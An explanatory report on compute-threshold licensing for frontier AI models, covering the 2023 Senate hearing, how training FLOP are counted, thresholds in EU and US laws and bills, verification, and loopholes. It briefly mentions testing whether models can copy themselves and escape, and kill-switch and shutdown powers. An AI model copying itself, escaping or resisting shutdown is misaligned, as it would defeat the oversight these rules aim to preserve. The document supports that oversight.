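# Compute-Threshold Licensing, Rollback and Kill-Switch Requirements for Advanced AI Models

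## What is being proposed, and why use computing power as the trigger?

Compute-threshold licensing is a proposed form of regulation for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. A developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would need official permission before releasing it. Fuller versions would also require testers to attack the model before release to look for dangerous abilities, and the developer to keep the means to withdraw or stop it afterwards. The idea came up in the US Senate in May 2023, and parts of it have since appeared in statutes, bills and executive orders in the United States and Europe.

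An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer passes large quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. One Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a common legal threshold, would take about 10,000 of these chips a year.

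Developers start with pre-training, a long run on broad data, and then refine the result in post-training, for example with narrower data, human ratings or practice using tools. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. A single answer takes far less compute than training did, though the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed that. A frontier model, one at or near the most capable of its time, is expensive to train, but anyone with a copy of its weights and enough hardware can run it.

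Deployment means making the model available to users. Often the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Developers and customers also build agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions over many steps with tools, accounts or other software.

### The parts of the package

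A compute threshold determines which models are covered. These models cannot be released until a regulator grants a licence, and red-teaming, which is structured adversarial testing, gives the regulator evidence for that decision. The other two requirements apply after release. Rollback means replacing a deployed model with an earlier version or a backup system, and a kill switch is the technical and organisational ability to stop a model running and cut off access to it.

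Without the threshold, either every university group and start-up would have to apply for a licence, or officials would decide case by case whom to regulate, probably late.

Without the licence, a regulator could still fine a developer that broke the rules, but only after the model was released. That is tolerable for products the maker can recall, but model weights are harder to get back. When Meta announced its LLaMa model in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *FRONTIER AI REGULATION*, 2023).

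A licensing office with no red-teaming results would know the size of the training run and would otherwise have to take the developer's word. Size is a poor guide to any particular ability. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers put such jumps down to all-or-nothing scoring. That is little comfort to an examiner, because in many dangerous tasks, too, only a complete answer is of any use. Anderljung and colleagues would tie the test results to a scale of outcomes:

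- release without extra restrictions, where severe harm is very unlikely;
- release under close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, where the tests leave real uncertainty;
- release with safeguards such as identity checks on customers, where some uses are dangerous and others are safe;
- no release, where the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence.

The proposals include rollback and shutdown because those tests will miss things. Nobody can try a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding new ones. They learned after release that asking a language model to reason step by step makes it markedly better at solving problems. Years after GPT-3's release, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. If nobody could reverse a licensed deployment, the scheme would depend on one judgement made before most of the evidence was available.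 Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to have the "legal and technical ability to quickly roll back deployed models", and they accept that this means developers should hold back from publishing weights until doing so looks safe enough.

Policy writers call any measure that limits a model after release "deployment correction", and full shutdown is the most extreme form. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

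### The 2023 hearing

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had already proposed most of these parts to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Asked for specific rules, he suggested a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before deployment, models would have to pass set tests, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent auditors would check the results. He wanted the scheme for the more powerful systems he expected, and said that the models of the day did not need it.

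Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, proposed the oversight after release. He wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and then a monitoring agency with authority "to call things back". He was partly worried about agents. He told senators that a few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to outside software, programmers outside OpenAI built Auto-GPT, which gave a model access to source code and the internet. A review of ChatGPT alone might never have considered Auto-GPT.

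IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She saw no need for a new agency, though she granted that some tools might "potentially" require a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono's reply identified the main difficulty, which is that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule that sorts AI by use has trouble classifying a general-purpose model. Montgomery's approach still suits a system built for one job, such as screening loan applications. But to act before the release of a model that can do thousands of jobs, a regulator needs a rule based on some property of the model itself.

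Senator Jon Ossoff asked what that property should be. Altman answered that the "easiest" line would be the amount of compute that goes into a model, and that the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a line based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He thought such a line would be more accurate but harder to draw.

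### Why compute

The case for compute begins with scaling laws, which are measured mathematical relationships between the resources used to train a model and its loss, the amount of error in its predictions. As training compute rises, along with the data and the number of weights, loss falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, though less evenly. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them, which makes a failure more harmful. Training compute is therefore a rough indicator of how much harm a model could cause.

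Timing matters at least as much. A developer has to plan its compute before a large run starts, so it can tell a regulator in advance that a model will cross the threshold. A capability test requires at least a partly trained model, whose weights could already be stolen. Heim and Koessler found that direct risk estimates and capability evaluations track danger better than compute does, but are much harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. The number of users, another possible trigger, is unknown until the model is on the market.

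Compute use is also fairly hard to misreport, because a company that rents out data centres can confirm how much a customer used without seeing how the customer designed its model. A developer could stay under the threshold by training with less compute, but with the same methods this would usually produce a weaker model, which the regulator can accept.

Another reason to use compute is that its cost rises roughly in proportion to the amount used, and in 2023 the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars to create. A high threshold therefore covers a handful of rich companies and exempts academics, hobbyists and most start-ups. Altman and Marcus had both warned senators about rules that only large firms could afford to follow. A compute threshold addresses that concern for small developers that stay small, but it does less for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, who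 would face the licensing process when money was tightest.

Still, compute is a proxy, and its advocates call it a crude one. A small model built to design toxic molecules could be more dangerous than a large general one, and Anderljung and colleagues leave such narrow models to other laws. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Post-training makes compute an even less reliable measure, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that improvements increasingly come from that stage.

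Most defenders of compute thresholds therefore give them a limited role. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Heim and Koessler argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. In a licensing scheme built on that advice, developers whose models exceeded the threshold would have to apply for a licence, and whether they got one would depend on test results. Refusing to license any model above a certain size would need some other justification.

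### Licensing and other duties

Crossing a compute threshold can trigger many different duties, and most of those now in force are much less strict than a licensing requirement. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the regulator approves it. Some proposals would instead allow release unless the government judges the model dangerous and blocks it. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay release under licensing, but not under a blocking power.

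Registration only tells the government that a developer or a model exists. The EU AI Act imposes a duty of this kind by requiring a company to notify the European Commission when its general-purpose model passes the Act's threshold. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers above a higher threshold to report their training plans and red-teaming results, but did not make them wait for approval.

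Disclosure duties require a company to publish or report how it handles risk. California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In an audit, an outsider checks the company's work. Several US bills would assign this work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government. Licensing auditors is separate from licensing AI models, and a bill may do either without the other.

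Courts impose liability after harm has occurred. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The prospect of paying damages may well make a company more careful, but it is a weaker deterrent for a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

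Anderljung and colleagues considered nearly all of these options in July 2023, and their white paper remains the fullest early statement of the licensing idea. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim, according to a note on the first page. They started from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a deployed model can fail, and models spread quickly. They expected voluntary standards to fall short. They thought a supervisory authority that could impose fines would be stronger but would act after the fact, so they turned to licensing, which is routine for airlines, power stations, medicines and banks.

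A licence could apply at either of two stages. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval, in that developers would have to prove they had met safety standards before releasing a model. A development licence would apply earlier, before or during training, and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The argument for licensing development is that a model can do harm before any public release, because it may be stolen or the company may use it internally. Other industries less often require permission at the development stage, but there are precedents. US law requires a special certificate to fly experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

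The paper was more cautious than its later reputation as a licensing manifesto might suggest. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted "only" for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also feared that early rules would lock in poor tests, and that a regulator without enough expertise would depend on the companies it supervised. Senator Richard Blumenthal had put the concern about expertise more bluntly at the May hearing, saying that companies would "run circles" around an agency without scientific staff. These concerns don't rule out licensing in principle, but they make its value depend on whether good tests and capable examiners exist when the law takes effect.

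When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked. Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier call for a licensing agency.

As of 4 December 2026, no US statute imposes the whole package of licensing, rollback and kill-switch requirements. Of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would create a full licensing regime. Federal review of new models before release is officially voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, doubts that it is voluntary in practice, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models.

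## Where is the compute line drawn, and how is compute counted?

Most American laws and bills on frontier models set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of that, and one bill in Congress uses a dollar amount. Developers calculate their own compute totals, so a threshold means little unless the law also specifies how to count.

### Two ways to count

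The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for counting compute, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a computer runs each token forward through the model to make a prediction. This takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backward to find out how each weight should change, which takes about four more. For a model with P weights (also called parameters) and D training tokens, that gives

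training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half the American one.

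The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Using all 236 billion parameters would give 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

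The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used for Llama 3.1, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it runs at about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 26 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for 69 days.

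Utilisation is the least certain of these numbers. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples, and at that rate the same 26 million chip-hours would come to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Precision also affects the count, because chips run faster when they work with shorter, less exact numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers performs more FLOP per chip-hour and reaches the threshold sooner.

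Companies may use any method that, in their best judgement, comes within 30% of the true figure. A company could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when it had used 1.04 × 10²⁵. That error is tolerable for a first filter but awkward for a licensing rule, because it could change whether a model near the line needs permission.

### What goes into the total

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it says it will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training and any later training by the same company, even after release, because the Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as one model. A model could cross the threshold months after its launch, so the company has to keep tracking the total.

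The compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model) also counts if the company keeps the data private. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. Generating text requires only the forward step, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token, rather than the six that training takes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then uses the model to generate 6 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions (1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and trains the model on the best tenth (3.6 × 10²³ FLOP). The total is about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model crosses the EU's 10²⁵ threshold during post-training.

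The company can leave out the compute it spent on:

- tests of the model, including red-teaming;
- experiments that only taught the researchers something;
- auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training;
- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- training a "parent" model whose abilities the company passes on to the new one, a technique called distillation.

The last of these exclusions is probably the most important. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large parent model and then have it generate private training data for a small one. The compute used to generate the data would count towards the small model's total, but the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the parent would not. The small model could therefore fall below the threshold even though it was trained on data from one far above it.

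American state laws are much less detailed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly identical wording. Neither definition mentions synthetic data or distillation, so a company could calculate different totals for the same model under EU and New York rules.

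Rules also have to settle whether a start-up that fine-tunes another company's open-weight model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission treats the start-up as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the start-up can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall short of this, and the guidelines accept that few modifications currently reach it. New York's definition of a frontier developer also seems to leave out a company that adds only a little training to someone else's model, because it covers those who have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold.

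### The thresholds compared

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold of the main frameworks. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A company can contest this presumption with benchmark results and other evidence of the model's capabilities, but not by arguing that its safeguards have made a powerful model safe. It must comply while the Commission considers its case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

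In the United States, the 10²⁶ figure appeared in Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked), and later state laws match it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. California's governor signed the first of these laws, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York had passed a different version, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scope as identical apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. Illinois followed in July 2026.

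South Korea's position is less clear. Its AI Basic Act and enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) traces the 10²⁶ figure to the ministry's notice of the draft decree. In December 2025 the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the promulgated decree left out the drafted safety provisions. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so it is safer to treat the Korean figure as a proposal.

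At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also use 10²⁶. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, has since proposed a revised version, but the figures below are from the July text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the bill with the threshold in dollars.

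| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Revenue or spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked | Over 10²⁶ | None |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the fuller duties |
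| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027; some duties start in 2028 | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Law, in force since January 2026, but sources conflict on the final decree | At least 10²⁶ in the draft decree | None in the drafted figure |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Over 10²⁶ | Two upper tiers, based on three years of revenue and AI spending |
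| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Compute worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in annual revenue from the covered technology |

Compute is rarely the only test. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A weather model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would fall outside all of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to any AI system that cost enough to develop, general-purpose or not.

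In the states, the revenue test separates a "large frontier developer" from other frontier developers, who have fewer duties. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities. A revenue test can miss an AI company that raises and spends billions before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Its base tier has no revenue floor, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, so the basic transparency and reporting duties begin when a developer crosses the compute threshold. The middle tier requires at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned nothing would stay in the base tier. The top tier, at $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would cover roughly five companies.

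These frameworks also differ on who may change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust the EU's figure, and add other indicators, by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it, and would have to review it at least every two years. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another federal bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, which the Secretary of Energy could propose to change but only Congress could alter. A threshold that can only rise protects companies from a sudden expansion of the rules. It would be the wrong design if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, because officials would need new legislation to regulate them.

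### A threshold in dollars

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud computing prices. Because the threshold is based on rental prices, a company that owns its chips can't avoid it by citing low running costs.

To convert the threshold into FLOP, divide $100 million by the hourly price of a chip, then multiply by the work the chip does in an hour. At $3.38 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 29.6 million chip-hours. With 3,600 seconds in an hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ effective FLOP per second, that is about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rental prices vary a good deal between providers and contracts, and the result varies with them:

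| Price per H100-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Equivalent threshold | Cost of Llama 3.1 405B's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.49 | 67 million | 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $39 million |
| $3.38 | 30 million | 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $89 million |
| $7.50 | 13 million | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $197 million |

At all three prices, the bill's threshold lies between the EU's and the states'. Llama 3.1 405B would be exempt at the two lower prices but over the threshold at the highest. The bill has the Secretary of Homeland Security determine the market price, so whether some models were covered would depend on the price the Secretary chose.

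As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the threshold in FLOP rises. Prices may fall because cloud companies charge less for an old chip or because a new chip does more work for each dollar. If the cost per FLOP halved, the $3.38 threshold would double to about 8.5 × 10²⁵. If the cost fell to a tenth, the threshold would be 4.3 × 10²⁶, far above the states' line. A chip shortage would lower the threshold again. A threshold fixed in FLOP gets cheaper to reach, so it covers more developers each year, including smaller ones. A dollar threshold continues to cover only big spenders, but it would exempt some models next year that it would have covered this year.

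Cost thresholds also depend on when compute is priced. One part of New York's original definition, in an earlier text from the New York State Senate, combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost above $100 million at average cloud prices when training started, so later price changes could not affect whether a model met it. The AI Kill Switch Act does not give a date for the price, so it is unclear whether a model could drop out of coverage as prices fell. The bill requires the Secretary to update its definitions every year, which would be a chance to clarify this.

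### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It found another 22 that it thought were below this threshold but could not rule out. The list runs to about mid-2025 and does not count fine-tuned versions separately. Since a model never leaves such a list, the number in December 2026 must be higher.

Only 25 of the 33 have a numerical estimate, and only two of those exceed 10²⁶. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so it could be below 10²⁶.

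The counts will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. A licensing office could examine a handful of models a year in depth, but hardly a hundred. Epoch AI concludes from its own forecast that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time.

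### Who could check the figure

In the EU, a company should estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it. New York and Illinois require developers to publish certain information when they release a frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, but not its training compute.

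An auditor could check a company's compute total fairly well from its training logs, which record the chips and hours used. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor each year and give it the materials it reasonably needs. The requirement is not written as a compute audit, though, and it covers only companies already known to be over the threshold, so it wouldn't find a developer that had crossed the threshold without disclosing it.

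Outsiders can estimate compute from a model's test scores, but not precisely. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Outsiders can use scores to flag a model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest, but not to determine which side of a threshold a model is on when it is close. They can't use this method at all on a model that the company has never released.

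Cloud records are the best evidence when a developer rents its chips. A bill shows the type of chip, the number and the hours, which are three of the four terms in the hardware formula. Even without the fourth, the utilisation rate, a regulator can calculate an upper limit. A customer that rented 26 million H100-hours could have done at most about 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the chip's rated speed, so it could not have crossed 10²⁶ on those chips unless it used lower-precision numbers. But the bill does not show whether the customer was training a model or running one, and a developer could divide its work among several providers. Large developers such as Google and Meta own data centres, so no independent provider has records of their runs there. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the state laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, a failed California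 bill, would also have covered compute providers.

Chip inventories could help with private data centres. Very few companies design the most advanced chips, and their sales records would show who had bought enough to attempt a large run. Executive Order 14110 used a version of this idea by requiring companies to report very large computing clusters as well as large models. An inventory shows the most compute a company could use, which helps rule developers out. It is weaker evidence that a run took place, and it misses chips that buyers have resold or smuggled.

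Power use is a cruder sign of a large training run. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 69 million H100-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need roughly 32,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, which a utility would certainly notice. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would need only 4.5 megawatts to finish in 90 days and could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Newer chips do more work per watt, so these power figures will fall. A large site could also be running inference for customers, which electricity meters can't distinguish from training.

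Employees know what a run is for, and none of these records show that, so a whistleblower may be the most likely source for a run that a company has deliberately concealed. Whistleblowers are also the least dependable source, since a regulator can't count on getting a tip when it needs one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels and protections for staff in the new Illinois law. CSIS found such protections in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in the RAISE Act. The Illinois definition of a "covered employee" is narrow. It covers people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only keeps the training cluster running might not qualify.

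## Does training compute still pick out the dangerous models?

A regulator could measure training compute correctly and still examine the wrong models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, sets out two conditions for an effective training threshold. Training dangerous models must require large clusters of chips that a government can monitor, and models trained below the threshold must stay harmless. Most objections concern the second condition.

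In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that thresholds as implemented are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence is small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also noted that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting the scale at which a particular ability appears.

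The model pairs are weaker evidence than they look. A small model trained on much more text can use more compute than its parameter count suggests. The smaller model in both pairs is also the newer one, so the comparisons mainly show that developers get more ability from each FLOP over time. They don't show that compute has stopped mattering among models of the same year, which would be a much more serious problem for a threshold.

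### How closely compute and ability still move together

Among the most advanced models, performance still depends heavily on training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effect of scale from the effects of techniques shared across the field and techniques particular to one company. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Company-specific effects explained 14–18% of performance differences, but the growth in compute outweighed them.

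Epoch AI similarly describes general capabilities as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. The correlation with release date complicates a fixed threshold, because the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year.

That effect may have grown since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Larger pre-training runs alone probably can't explain the difference. Part of it comes from reinforcement learning, which the EU, New York and Illinois rules count toward the compute total, and part from longer answers at inference, which they don't count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites these two reasons when it uses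 pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong.

All these studies measure general performance, which is only loosely related to danger. A regulator can infer from them that this year's largest models are probably this year's most capable, but not that a model below 10²⁶ FLOP is safe.

### Better algorithms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, gives three estimates of how fast they are falling. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at a fourfold improvement a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold one. At Epoch AI's rate, an ability that takes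 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years and 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: developers replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows, so a laboratory with a modest budget would have gained less than the headline rates suggest. If that pattern holds, dangerous abilities will reach low-compute models more slowly than they would if the compute needed for a given ability halved at regular intervals. The estimate is an extrapolation, though, and is sensitive to how well the older networks would have scaled.

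Lawmakers could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but each cut would bring more developers with less money under the rules. Heim and Koessler discuss a moving threshold as an alternative, such as a tenth of the largest training run to date. Hooker would tie the threshold to a percentile of the models released that year. Either rule would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but would also release older models from scrutiny once bigger ones had overtaken them, even if the older models were still dangerous.

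*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the number. The FRONTIER Act would allow its compute figure to be raised but never lowered, which is well short of what the report recommends.

### Four loopholes

A developer can also cut its compute on purpose. Cohere, an AI company, warns in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* that developers might game the number instead of reducing risk. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to do so and propose a legal fix for each. They were writing about the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110.

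| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of an existing model | None, but the developer may not have to add the two stages together | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Distillation and other reuse of a trained model | Up to about 10-fold | Cover any model whose "teacher" was above the threshold, or cut the threshold tenfold |
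| Expansion, which adds new parameters to a trained model | 20–76% | Lower the US threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2 × 10²⁵ to be cautious |
| Extra inference | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute; more in maths and coding | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total |

The 15% figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1% between runs, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2% fall before concluding that a model has improved. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, a 14.4% increase, which they round up to 15%.

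Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning with another 2 × 10²⁵ would count, because it is 22% of the original, and would take the model over 10²⁶. Fine-tuning with 1.2 × 10²⁵ would not count, because it is only 13%, even though the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁶. The rule spares companies from reporting every small adjustment. But a 2% change in average loss is a poor guide to whether a model has gained a dangerous capability, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge cases in which fine-tuning with under 1% of the original compute greatly improved performance. New York and Illinois have since closed this loophole with a simpler rule that counts all fine-tuning.

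Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher", is harder to deal with. The tenfold saving is a rough upper figure. Some of the examples behind it give the student's size rather than its compute, and in one experiment the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a saving of only 2.5 times. Another student, MiniMA, used 50 times less compute than its teacher. In reinforcement learning, reusing an earlier system cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match that system, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it. Reuse therefore saves more compute when copying an existing ability than when going beyond it, so a new danger is still likely to appear first in a large model.

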